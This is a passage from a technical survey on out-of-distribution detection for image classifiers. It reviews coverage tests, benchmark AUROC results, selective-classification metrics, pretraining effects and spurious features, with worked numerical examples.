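The most useful TDS guarantees require Gaussian, log-concave or random ±1 training inputs. The features of trained networks are not known to satisfy any of these conditions, and there are reasons to expect that they don't. Features taken directly after a ReLU are never negative, so they can't be Gaussian. Neural collapse gathers features into one tight cluster per class, whereas a log-concave distribution has a single peak.

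The weaker assumptions are more plausible. Some of the regression results require bounded features, and the last-layer features of a ReLU network are bounded because pixel values are. But those results, like iterative Chow filtering, also require hypercontractivity, which limits how much rare extreme values can dominate the average of a polynomial. A feature that equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a mean square 10,000 times its squared mean. Such features would make the running-time bounds far worse, and networks may well have many of them.

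Klivans and colleagues point out that, for halfspaces through the origin, the algorithm can test the training inputs instead of assuming their distribution. It then rejects if the inputs fail the test, and strongly clustered features might well fail it. No comparable check exists for *λ*, which is small only if some classifier in the family, applied to the network's features, is accurate on both training and deployment inputs. Checking this would require deployment labels, which the tester does not have.

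## Image benchmarks: which inputs the tests catch and which they miss

Researchers run experiments, mostly on photographs, to measure how well coverage tests work on the features that trained networks compute, because the theorems do not establish this.

### The standard trial

An experimenter fits the coverage test to a network's training features, then uses it to score held-out ID images and images from an unrelated collection, which serve as the OOD inputs. Ranking all the images by score gives the AUROC and the FPR95.

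Seleznova and colleagues ran this trial with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. They used six OOD datasets, one of house numbers, one of texture close-ups, and four of scenes. They computed the AUROC for each OOD dataset and averaged the six results. They kept each method's settings the same on every dataset. Kernel PCA had a small advantage because they chose its constant *γ* based on its ImageNet results.

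Nearly all the images in these OOD datasets belong to classes that are not in the training set, so the results concern new-class shift. They provide little evidence about how a test treats a darker or blurrier photograph of a familiar class.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Seleznova and colleagues compared two CIFAR-100 networks. One, with 50 layers, started from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much broader version of ImageNet, before they tested it in a form tuned to CIFAR-100. The other, with 34 layers, had trained on CIFAR-100 alone. They also compared a pretrained and an unpretrained network on ImageNet itself, with four OOD collections: two of scenes, one of wild species and one of textures. The average AUROCs were:

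| Score | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.617 | 0.715 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.907 | 0.837 | 0.747 | 0.436 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| Regularised PCA | 0.926 | 0.856 | 0.749 | 0.874 |
| Kernel PCA (CoRP) | 0.954 | 0.877 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
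| GradPCA | 0.940 | 0.655 to 0.875, by layer | 0.821 | 0.902 |

On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, every feature-based score detected OOD images better than the network's own confidence did. With each threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, confidence accepted 69% of the OOD images, Mahalanobis distance 43%, regularised PCA 30%, GradPCA 28% and kernel PCA 23%.

On the network trained from scratch, the advantage of the two distance scores nearly disappears. Mahalanobis distance's lead over confidence falls from 0.086 on the pretrained network to 0.016. It also misses slightly more OOD images than confidence does, 73% against 72%. Regularised PCA and kernel PCA keep a modest lead.

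GradPCA's result on that network depends on which layers supply the gradients. Seleznova and colleagues tried nine groups of layers, and the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.875. The best group differed between networks, and they recommend choosing the layers by experiment, which a tester can't do without OOD images.

Acceptance rates also vary widely between OOD collections, which the averages don't show. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.4% of the textures but 82% of the images in one set of scenes. Kernel PCA accepted 0.1% of the textures and 58% of the same scenes, so testing on textures alone would have made both methods look almost perfect.

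In the ImageNet tests on the network trained from scratch, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. It scored 0.919 on textures but between 0.23 and 0.31 on the scenes and the wild species, so it usually ranked those images as more normal than ImageNet's own. This may be partly because Seleznova and colleagues fitted the score to only 50,000 ImageNet images, or about 50 per class. They fitted the nearest-neighbour score to 10,000. But they used the same sample sizes for the pretrained network, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.921 on the wild species.

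Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours did better on the pretrained ImageNet network than on the one without pretraining, kernel PCA did equally well on both, and confidence, regularised PCA and GradPCA did worse on the pretrained one. These results, from Seleznova and colleagues' table, don't support their description of the pretrained trial as harder for every detector. The pretrained network also had 101 layers and the other had 50, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the differences.

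The CIFAR-10 results are similarly mixed. Pretraining raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.941 to 0.990 and the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.904 to 0.984, but lowered the regularised PCA AUROC from 0.926 to 0.910. The published kernel PCA figures for the pretrained CIFAR-10 network are nearly identical to those for CIFAR-100, which suggests that the CIFAR-100 figures were copied by mistake. For example, the kernel PCA FPR95 on one set of scenes is 56%, which is close to the nearest-neighbour FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (60%) but far from the one on CIFAR-10 (10%).

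Foreign classes that resemble the training classes are harder to detect. Seleznova and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100 images, a pairing called near-OOD. On the network trained from scratch, all eleven scores compared accepted more than half of the foreign images. On the pretrained network, the nearest-neighbour score accepted only 19%.

GradPCA had the highest average AUROC over the six main trials, although its designers ran the comparison. It also came first on a pretrained vision transformer, with 0.914 against 0.883 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.838 for confidence. No method was best in every test. DICE, which drops the smaller weights from the head before computing a confidence-type score, was best on the ImageNet network trained from scratch, at 0.917, but scored 0.347 on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network.

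Small differences in such tables deserve little weight. Seleznova and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in random seed and had nearly identical accuracy. Across the ten, GradPCA's average AUROC ranged from 0.862 to 0.898, and its FPR95 on images of house numbers ranged from 37% to 65%.

### Why pretraining changes the results

A network pretrained on a broad collection of images learns many features that it would not learn from CIFAR-100 alone, and some of them remain after fine-tuning. A photograph of woven cloth may then strongly activate features that CIFAR-100 images barely activate, which gives it a large residual. In the worked example, D had the same three features as A, but a pretrained network might have a fourth feature that separates them.

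Seleznova and colleagues distinguish coverage tests, which rely on regular structure in the ID features, from detectors that rely on signs of abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence. Broad pretraining improves that structure, but the researchers suggest that general-purpose features suppress the signs of abnormal behaviour. GAIA, which measures irregularities in how the pixels influence the output, fits this account. One version had an AUROC of 0.886 on the CIFAR-100 network trained from scratch and 0.640 on the pretrained one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise find that the learned features largely determine which detectors work.

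This account doesn't explain why pretraining lowered GradPCA's score on ImageNet. ImageNet's thousand classes may already use most of the directions that pretraining provides, which would leave less unused space for out-of-distribution images to fall into, but the comparison doesn't test this.

Pretraining can also help because the network may have already seen the classes that a test treats as new. Li and colleagues, who argue that detection methods answer the wrong question, compared 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used confidence as the score. Among the more accurate networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the classes tested as new, had a much higher AUROC than others with almost the same accuracy.

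The networks in Seleznova and colleagues' trials were also pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The trials used different OOD collections, but ImageNet-21K covers thousands of kinds of object, so it probably includes images similar to many of those in the collections. In deployment, detection is likely to be weaker for inputs that are also new to the pretraining data, such as a type of industrial defect that nobody has photographed before.

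### Features that overlap

Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of new images from those classes correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' along the first two principal components. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

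This was a small network with an unusually narrow task, so Li and colleagues also measured overlap in networks trained on all of ImageNet. Their method was to give a classifier information that a coverage test never has:

1. Compute the last-layer features of ImageNet images and of images from one OOD collection.
2. Train a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, to tell the two groups of features apart, with the correct group given for every training example.
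3. Measure its AUROC on held-out images from both groups.

If even the oracle confuses some ID and OOD images, a test fitted only to ID features is unlikely to separate them. Li and colleagues therefore treat 1 minus the oracle's AUROC as error that no feature-based method can remove. This error was substantial for the harder OOD collections and fell very slowly as networks got larger. The largest of the twelve networks they compared, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

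This error is not strictly irreducible, because the oracle can draw only flat boundaries. If the ID features formed a ring with the OOD features in the middle, the oracle would do no better than chance, but a nearest-neighbour test would separate the two groups perfectly. Flat boundaries work much better in hundreds of dimensions than in two, so the true overlap is probably only slightly smaller than the measured overlap. The measurement also covers only the last layer, so a test that uses earlier layers, as GradPCA can, might still find a difference.

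When OOD and ID features overlap, the network's confidence doesn't help to separate the inputs, because the head computes it from the same features. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence that it gave to real trucks. Unlike coverage tests, confidence scores can also mistake an ambiguous ID input for an OOD one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network is rightly unsure which label to give them. Confidence-type scores separated those photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

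All of this overlap arises by accident, but people can also make inputs on purpose so that their features fall inside the covered region.

### Directions that help and directions that don't

Overlap explains only part of the error. An out-of-distribution image may differ from the training images in a few directions in feature space. A distance score adds up all directions, so ordinary variation in the others can hide the difference.

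Suppose there are 500 independent, normally distributed features. An ordinary input then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. An out-of-distribution input whose deviation adds 20 to that distance is hard to tell from an ordinary one, and the AUROC is about 0.67. If the whole deviation lies in 32 directions and the test uses only those, an ordinary input has a squared distance of about 32, with a standard deviation of about 8, and the same deviation gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

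Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in real networks by computing principal components from ID and OOD features together and keeping the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average across four ImageNet networks. In the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The features contained the information needed to detect most of the OOD images, but the ordinary test gave it too little weight.

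A tester can't reproduce this improvement, because choosing the components requires the OOD images. The choice also doesn't transfer between OOD collections. In the smaller vision transformer, the 32 components that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and wild species considerably worse. This is stronger evidence against coverage tests than a low score on any one benchmark, because it means no fixed choice of directions suits every kind of OOD input.

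Several methods estimate the useful directions from ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that ViM and a corrected form of Mahalanobis distance helped on older convolutional networks, but did about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance, or worse, on vision transformers. They also added a Mahalanobis score to the network's confidence, which improved texture detection in some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other collections.

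Two studies support looking in the low-variance directions, which many methods discard. Gul and colleagues report that their score for these directions, combined with a check against the head's weights, consistently improved AUROC and FPR95 over strong competing methods on convolutional networks and transformers. Di Salvo and colleagues also found evidence for looking in these directions on medical images.

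An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests the opposite. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike, removing the extra weight on low-variance directions. In a convolutional ImageNet network, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step, even though the altered matrix described the ID features less and less accurately.

These findings could both hold, because the best directions may depend on the foreign images. Low-variance directions may be best for cell images from another laboratory but poor for new classes that resemble ImageNet's. Gul and colleagues' gains may also come partly from the check against the head's weights. But a tester who doesn't know which foreign images will arrive has no good way to choose between the two approaches.

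Fang and colleagues' kernel PCA changes the shape of the region instead of choosing among directions, and the table suggests this is worth doing on CIFAR-100. This method also depends on details. Fang and colleagues report that the Gaussian kernel, probably the most common choice, detects OOD images very badly on raw features. The kernel works only after each feature vector is divided by its length.

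Another option is to give the network foreign examples during training. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "something else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups. It often failed to recognise hamsters and mice as foreign, since they are more like porcupines.

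A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of images from outside its classes. It improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most datasets of new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy on altered or newly collected images of the familiar classes by more than 10%. That loss would outweigh the better detection for a night-time camera that should keep working in the dark.

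### Whether the question is the wrong one

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived and that a detector should instead estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution.

Seleznova and colleagues don't respond to that paper directly, but their definition of the task implies a reply. The probability that an input came from another distribution depends on what that other distribution is. Suppose an image has a probability density of 0.1 under the training distribution, 0.05 under one foreign source and 0.2 under another. If training and foreign inputs are equally common, the best rule accepts the image when the first source is the alternative and flags it when the second is. The network's output for the image is the same in both cases, so they argue that the foreign source shouldn't affect the verdict. Asking only whether the training distribution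 could have produced the image avoids the problem.

That is a good argument for their definition, but it doesn't solve the problem of overlap. A distribution of aeroplanes, cats and trucks could not produce a photograph of a dog, yet the test accepts one. Seleznova and colleagues also describe the ID distribution as the inputs that the network can classify correctly. Under that description, the network would be likely to misclassify any input the test flags, but coverage tests don't fit their regions to correctly classified inputs.

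The other reply is that better features will shrink the overlap. The CIFAR results for distance scores support this, and Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally improves detection, but they object that the improvement is too slow. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of six standard methods did worse than the oracle at every network size, and even the oracle was imperfect at the largest size.

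Existing features may also contain more information than the usual scores use. *CORE* (2026) is based on the idea that images of one class share a pattern in the residual, the part of the feature vector that the head doesn't use to score that class. An out-of-distribution image can match the class's score without sharing this pattern. If the idea is right, comparing an input's residual with the typical residual of its assigned class could catch some images that a single distance misses. Even the dogs might be easier to detect this way, since the AUROC of 0.537 is for Mahalanobis distance only.

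### A trained class labelled as foreign

A benchmark score also depends on whether the experimenter has labelled the images correctly. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a case where a labelling mistake made working detectors look useless. The benchmark used scanned documents, not photographs, but the same mistake is possible with any input.

Balachandran tested a detector that switches off parts of a network, records how the feature vector responds as a list of 77 numbers, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of that list. With memos as the OOD class, the AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, so the detector usually scored memos as more normal than ID documents.

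The reason was that the network had trained on memos. Whoever built the test had wanted a foreign class that resembled the others, and had picked one of the training classes without removing it from the training data. The region fitted to the training features therefore included the memos, and accepting them was the correct answer. Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the network and fitted the detectors again:

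| Score | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| The 77-number detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the features | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours on the features | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier given the OOD labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

In a check that required no retraining, Balachandran kept the original network and replaced the memos with advertisements, which were not in its training data. The 77-number detector's AUROC rose to 0.936. Balachandran also retrained the network without three other document classes, one at a time, and the detector's AUROCs were between 0.818 and 0.891. An experiment on newsgroup messages confirmed the effect in ordinary text.

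The last row of the table suggests that such mistakes can be found by looking for classes that a linear classifier separates perfectly but every coverage-type score detects poorly. The linear classifier could separate memos perfectly because the network had learned to distinguish them from other documents. A class that is new but hard to detect usually doesn't show this pattern. For one newsgroup that the network had not trained on, the coverage-type scores were between 0.51 and 0.60, but the linear classifier reached only 0.882. Balachandran tested this rule on image networks by deliberately mislabelling training classes. It identified 18 of the 20 mislabelled cases and raised one false alarm in 32 correctly built ones.

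The rule flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image collections, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the foreign set. Balachandran attributes this to the pair's difficulty, not to a mistake. Pairing two separate collections, as Seleznova and colleagues did, therefore seems to avoid the mistake. The risk is greater when an experimenter splits one collection into familiar and foreign classes.

A low AUROC can thus result from wrong labels, but it can also have other causes. Mahalanobis distance also scored below 0.5 on the ImageNet network trained from scratch, where a mislabelled class is an unlikely explanation because GradPCA and DICE reached 0.90 and 0.92 on the same images. Balachandran also cites a 2023 audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, which found objects from the ID classes in widely used OOD collections for ImageNet, including some collections where more than half of the images contained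 them. The benchmark counts a miss when a test accepts such an image, even though accepting it may be correct.

Even when the OOD labels were correct, no detector fitted without them matched a linear classifier that was given them. Across 19 correctly built trials on seven datasets, that classifier had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the 77-number lists. Li and colleagues found the same kind of gap between their oracle and Mahalanobis distance. In both studies, the network usually responded differently to foreign and familiar inputs, but the tester would have needed examples of the foreign inputs to know which difference to look for.

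## Whether inputs that pass are classified correctly

The image benchmarks mostly measure whether a test detects out-of-distribution images. People who rely on a classifier usually care more about how many of the inputs that pass the test are misclassified.

### Counting the errors that get through

To score a test by the misclassified inputs it accepts, an experimenter sorts labelled inputs from most to least familiar, accepts them one at a time, and computes two error rates at each step. The selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The generalised risk is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and misclassified.

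AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all steps, and AUGRC is the average generalised risk. Lower is better for both. "Coverage" in these names means the share of inputs accepted, not the region the training features occupy.

Suppose a classifier classifies seven of ten inputs correctly. Test X ranks the three misclassified inputs first, ninth and tenth in familiarity, and test Y ranks them fifth, seventh and eighth.

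| Inputs accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, selective risk | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 13% | 22% | 30% | 32% |
| Y, selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 38% | 33% | 30% | 17% |
| X, generalised risk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 13% |
| Y, generalised risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 13% |

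Tests X and Y each rank the right answer above the wrong one in 14 of the 21 pairs, so they have the same AUROC for errors (0.67) and the same AUGRC. But X has nearly twice the AURC of Y because it ranks an error first, and that error makes up all of the accepted inputs at the first step and half of them at the second.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed AUGRC for this reason. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC favoured the method with the less accurate classifier and the worse ranking. The better method made 446 errors, and a handful near the top of its ranking decided the result. Such errors often involved ambiguous or mislabelled images. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets. Selective risk at a single threshold is still the right figure for a patient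 who wants to know how far to trust a result that has passed.

AUGRC also depends in a simple way on the classifier's accuracy *a* and the AUROC for errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For X and Y this gives 0.07 + 0.045, or 0.115. The table's 13% is slightly higher because the formula measures the area under a line that starts from zero inputs accepted. A test that ranked every error last would still score 0.045, the second term, and one that ranked inputs at random would score 0.15, so X and Y are closer to random than to perfect.

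### Familiarity against confidence

Researchers used to study misclassification detection and OOD detection separately, with different measures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from both fields in a benchmark called FD-Shifts, which counts a flag as correct only if the classifier is wrong. The benchmark uses AURC because AUROC alone can improve when a change in training adds errors that are easy to spot, even though the classifier is then wrong more often.

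One of their networks was a vision transformer that had pretrained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, its AURCs were:

| Inputs | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Distorted test images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New subclasses of the training classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
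| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

In the subclass trial, the network learned 20 broad groups, each with one kind of object missing. It might learn "large carnivores" from lions, tigers, bears and wolves, and then be tested on a leopard. A leopard has unfamiliar features, but "large carnivore" is still the right answer. Mahalanobis distance does badly in this trial, probably because it ranks many such correct answers among the least trustworthy. It does better than confidence only on two of the three sets of new classes, where every answer is wrong.

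Jaeger and colleagues found that no method they took from the literature beat plain confidence across the full range of shifts. They also found that many comparisons understate how well confidence performs. A very confident network's percentages round to exactly 100% when stored with ordinary 32-bit precision, so they can no longer be ranked. Using 64 bits raised the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95.

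Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier extended this benchmark to 22 scores, half computed from the head's output and half from the features. They trained convolutional networks in three different ways on each of four image datasets, and fine-tuned vision transformers on the same four. They then divided six foreign collections into near, middle and far groups, using distances in the feature space of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each setting they looked for the scores that were statistically tied with the best one. These were the most frequent winners:

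| Inputs | Convolutional networks | Fine-tuned vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | Confidence and other probability scores | Confidence and other probability scores |
| Near foreign images | Energy, largest class score | No consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA residual |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual length, ViM, pNML |

Energy is the logarithm in ViM's ranking formula. CTM compares the feature vector with the class means, fDBD uses that vector's distance from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide uses nearest neighbours. pNML is another score computed from the head's output.

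Only the first row of the table tests how well the scores separate right from wrong answers within the training classes, and no coverage test has the best result there. In the other rows, every out-of-distribution (OOD) image counts as an error, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared those images only with ID images that the classifier had got right. The gain for geometric scores as the shift grows therefore applies only to recognising OOD images. An engineer who expects both OOD images and misclassified ID images has good reason to use confidence and a coverage test together.

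Residual-based tests do much better on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link this to neural collapse. One of their measures, the mismatch between the class means and the head's weights, is zero under full collapse. It averaged 0.03 to 0.13 on the convolutional networks, depending on the dataset, and 0.85 to 1.27 on the transformers. When the features have collapsed, the class means describe the training data well and scores based on them work, but otherwise a subspace describes the data better.

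### Choosing a score from the features

If the geometry of the features determines which scores work, a tester could measure the geometry and choose a score without any OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with eight measures of collapse. For each of 22 scores, they fitted a small model that predicts from these measures whether the score will be among the best. They fitted the models on one convolutional design, VGG-13, and applied them to another, ResNet-18, which produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each ResNet-18 network.

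A shortlist's regret is the gap in AUGRC between its best member and the best of all 22 scores. The shortlists cut average regret by 55% on near foreign images, 75% on middle ones and 80% on far ones, compared with always using CTM, the strongest single choice.

Part of this gain comes from comparing the best of eight scores with a single score. Random shortlists of eight also had less regret than CTM. The predicted shortlists still reduced regret relative to random ones, by about 36% on near and middle images and 65% on far ones. The tester also has to pick one score from the shortlist, and finding the best one would require the OOD images that the method is meant to avoid using. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. For now the method seems useful only between closely related convolutional networks.

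### Combinations of feature values

Software testers measure coverage differently. Many faults appear only when two or more settings occur together, so testers count the combinations of settings they have tried. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, applied this idea to classifiers on six small data tables, such as chemical measurements of wines. They divided each continuous feature into five bins and listed the combinations of two, three or four binned values in the training data. They then measured the share of those combinations missing from the correctly classified test inputs and the share missing from the misclassified ones.

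The two shares differed in nearly every trial, which Cody and Freeman take as evidence that combinatorial coverage can be used to predict errors. They also tried metric learning, which transforms the features so that inputs of different classes lie further apart. In 10 of 18 comparisons, at least one of three such transformations increased the difference between the shares. In another five, the best transformation had no significant effect on it, and on the dataset of rice grains all three reduced it.

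This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two groups differ in size. The wine data leave about 36 wines for testing, and a classifier with 72% accuracy gets about 26 right and 10 wrong. Each wine has 13 features and so 78 pairs of values. Ten wines can contain at most 780 different pairs and 26 wines can contain far more, so the misclassified group will usually be missing more of the training pairs even if the errors are random. Cody and Freeman report that the difference grew with the classifier's accuracy, as group size alone would cause it to. Their transformations also used the labels of the test inputs, which a tester wouldn't have.

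### Deleting the similar training images

A stronger experiment changes what the training data cover and measures the effect on accuracy. CLIP is a good subject because it learned from hundreds of millions of web images and does well on drawings, which networks trained on ImageNet photographs often misclassify. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class name that best matches it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, asked whether CLIP does well on drawings because its training data contained similar ones.

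Researchers testing CLIP measured how similar each test image was to its nearest training image, using the angle between their feature vectors. This amounts to a nearest-neighbour coverage test, although the features came from a different CLIP model than the one that classified the images. Accuracy rose steadily with similarity. On a test set of sketches, CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the least similar images and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in the training data.

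To find out whether similarity caused the accuracy, they retrained CLIP without the similar images:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
2. Delete every image in CLIP's training data that is more similar to the sketch than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

For the sketches, this removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. The new model's training data resembled the sketches no more closely than ImageNet does, but accuracy fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Networks trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would get about 14%. So the similar images accounted for about 5 percentage points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

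The pruned data still contained many other drawings. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, step 2 removed the closest sketches of dogs and left sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and kept only images that a classifier confidently identified as photographs. This left 57 million images, and they trained CLIP on those and on a random selection of the same size:

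| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million chosen at random | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained no images in that style. Near-copies of the test images had made little difference.

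A coverage test's measure of similarity therefore has to match what the network can generalise from. Measured by distance to the nearest training image, the sketches would have been much less covered after the first deletion, but the network still classified most of them as well as before. Checking whether the training data contain any drawings would have predicted both results better, but a tester would have to know in advance that style was the property to measure.

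### What a correlation can show

The sketch results also show how a test can be weak even when its score clearly correlates with accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues averaged accuracy over groups of images with similar scores, which hides the variation within each group. Suppose half of the inputs are near-duplicates with 69% accuracy and the other half are dissimilar images with 35% accuracy. Average accuracy then follows similarity perfectly, but similarity separates individual errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.67, the same as X and Y in the ten-input example.

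If the test flagged the dissimilar half, it would reject 65 wrong answers for every 35 correct ones, and 31% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. Accepting everything would give an error rate of 48%, so the test may be worthwhile when errors are serious, but passing it is far from a guarantee that an answer is correct.

A correlation between coverage and accuracy doesn't show that coverage causes the accuracy. Images with close matches on the web may also be clearer or more typical, and so easier for any network to classify. The deletion experiment separates these explanations and indicates that the near-copies themselves contributed only a little.

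A correlation between a score and error, measured on one set of deployment inputs, can support a threshold for similar inputs, but it may not hold under a different shift. In FD-Shifts, for example, Mahalanobis distance did better than confidence on some new classes and much worse on new subclasses.

### Features that are easy to cover

So far the network's features have been fixed, but training also affects them, and the features that suit a coverage test may not suit other purposes. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for properties of the training classes that predict how well a network's features will work on new ones. Their main measure is the effective dimension of each class, roughly the number of directions in which its features vary, with extra weight on the points that matter most for telling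 classes apart. It enters a formula for how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes:

dimensions needed = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

Here *P* is the number of classes, *D* the effective dimension, *R* the effective radius (how widely each class spreads), and *Ψ* the utility (between 0 and 1). The left-hand side is the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which the classes stay separable at least half the time. Halving *D* halves this number, so low-dimensional classes are easier to separate.

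Low effective dimension predicted worse performance on new classes. Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, varying the training settings, then froze the features and fitted a new linear head to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In five designs, they found correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between effective dimension and the new head's accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself had correlations of only 0.12 to 0.76.

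They then applied the finding to public ImageNet networks that come in an older and a newer version, predicting which version would do better on nine other datasets. Choosing the version with higher dimension and utility was right 73% of the time, while choosing the one with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured both sides of this trade-off across the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more neural collapse were better for detecting out-of-distribution images (correlation 0.77) but worse for classifying new classes with a freshly trained head (correlation −0.60).

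They then built networks with two parts. In the first part, the encoder, an extra term in the training objective keeps features spread out. The second part, the projector, has fixed weights that push the features towards collapse. In a convolutional network called VGG17, the results averaged over eight foreign datasets were:

| Features | Foreign images accepted (FPR95) | Error of a new head on new classes |
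|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95% | 50% |
| Encoder of the two-part network | 88% | 42% |
| Projector of the two-part network | 65% | 66% |

Using the projector for detection and the encoder for new tasks gives better results on both, and the error on the original classes barely changes (12.6% against 12.2%).

Collapse can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary network's features were considerably more collapsed than the encoder's, yet it accepted more foreign images. The relation between the layers of one network therefore doesn't hold between different networks. Harun and colleagues also used the energy score for detection, so their evidence on coverage tests is indirect.

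Both studies use "OOD generalisation" to mean the accuracy of a new head trained on labelled examples of the new classes. This measures how much useful information the features retain. The original head would get every image of a new class wrong, and the results don't show how often it is right about the inputs a test accepts. They do suggest that making features more compact to improve a coverage test may discard information that a later task needs.

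### Familiar features, wrong label

A classifier can also be wrong because it relies on a familiar feature that only happens to accompany the right answer. A common example is a network that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Most training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the network can do well by using the background. It then labels a duck on a lawn as a landbird.

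An invented example has a training set of 1,000 photographs and a network with two features. The first feature is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The second is 1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's. The head adds twice the first feature to the second, and a positive score means "waterbird".

| Photographs | Number in training | Features | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
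| Waterbirds on water | 475 | (1, 1) | 3 | Right |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | (−1, 1) | −1 | Wrong |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | (1, −1) | 1 | Wrong |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | (−1, −1) | −3 | Right |

The classifier is 95% accurate on photographs like these. At a park where the ducks have left the pond, it misclassifies every duck. A box test accepts all the duck photographs because both features are within the training range. A nearest-neighbour test also accepts them if it uses no more than 25 neighbours, because 25 training photographs have exactly the same features.

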